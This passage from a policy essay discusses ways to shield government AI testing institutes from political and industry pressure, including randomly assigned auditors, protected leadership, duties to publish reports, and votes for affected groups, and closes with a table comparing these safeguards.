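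Private auditors would still be subject to political pressure, because a federal body would license and assign them. An administration in a dispute with one lab could drop an auditor that had been lenient with that lab, or assign it the harshest one available. Drawing auditors at random from a pool would partly fix this, because officials couldn't choose one for a particular purpose, but they could still decide who gets into the pool.

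A requirement to give reasons for a dismissal is weaker than a ban on dismissal, but it may be easier to defend in court. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen of them without doing so. A federal judge later ruled that this had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The requirement at least made the breach obvious, whereas interference is less obvious when the White House informally asks staff to report to it.

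Britain has more room to protect a director because its courts don't strike down acts of Parliament. Parliament could copy the rules for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts. The finance minister can't appoint or dismiss that office's chair unless a committee of members of Parliament agrees. A later government could ask Parliament to repeal these rules, but it would have to do so openly.

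Several overseers are harder to control than one. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. That is a change from the July version of FRONTIER, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as overriding state law in three areas. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also reports that California has proposed independent monitors at labs and emergency shutdown powers. Labs complain, with some justification, that following many sets of rules is expensive. But if the federal government muted a report on an American model, auditors in Illinois and testers in London would still be working.

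### Published reports and votes for affected groups

A duty to publish would counter the pressure to bury an unwelcome result. A workable rule might require a report within 60 days of a model's release. To withhold part of it for security reasons, an official would have to sign a public notice identifying the subject of the missing part, and a congressional committee would get the full text. Under such a rule, an official would have had to sign a notice for each report stopped by the June 2026 halt.

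Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar division for private verification. The company and the body that oversees verifiers would get the full findings, while the public would get a statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and its limitations. The company could respond and fix problems, the verifier would then retest, and any unresolved issue would stay on the record. Withholding the full findings from the public is a sensible way to keep attack methods private, but the public statement would need to be specific, because "passed with limitations" could describe nearly any model.

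Legislators have to make access compulsory before they impose a duty to publish, or at the same time. If access were still voluntary, a lab that feared a damaging finding could stop supplying its AI models, as in the bargaining model.

Seats for affected groups address the risk that an institute will consult only the people who already know how to talk to it. The experience of American farm research suggests that giving affected groups a vote on funding does more than requiring an institute to listen to them. Kalkar and colleagues found that current laws and bills on verification concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. They want verifiers to also serve the organizations that use AI and the people it affects, and they cite a proposal for red teams that include people with disabilities.

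Even an institute that tests only for security risks could consult the groups those risks affect. Hospitals and water companies suffer when hackers get better tools, and they know which of their systems are old and fragile. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so if a panel of these groups voted on how to use a tenth of staff time, it would control at least ten people's work. That would be enough for a serious project every year that no lab or minister had asked for. But the best-organized groups would probably take most of the seats, and members without security clearance could not see much of the work they were voting on.

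### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Source of drift it acts on | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose written in statute | Ministers who change the remit by announcement | Failure of vague farm statutes in court | Labs can influence the wording; the list of dangers can become outdated |
| Compulsory access | Fear of losing the next model | Nebraska tractor tests | Labs can still supply poor information; approval delays hurt small firms most |
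| Pooled fees | Dependence on one lab's money | Gujarat, with research money in the pool; NRC fees | Payers can lobby together for a smaller budget |
| Assigned testers with back-checks | A lab's power to choose a lenient tester | Gujarat, as part of a package | Few qualified testers; honest tests can disagree |
| Duty to publish, with security redactions | Pressure to bury unwelcome results | Nebraska's numbered reports | Officials can overuse secrecy; labs may refuse access if it is voluntary |
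| Protected leadership | Politicians who dismiss or bypass a director | Mixed: the dismissal of Hanson shows the limits | American courts may not uphold it |
| Seats for affected groups | Consultation with labs alone | Farmers' votes on sustainable farming grants | Organized groups dominate; secrecy limits what members can judge |
| Separation of testing from promotion | A tester whose own department gains from good news | Split of the Atomic Energy Commission | Old attitudes move with the staff; the tester may become too cautious |
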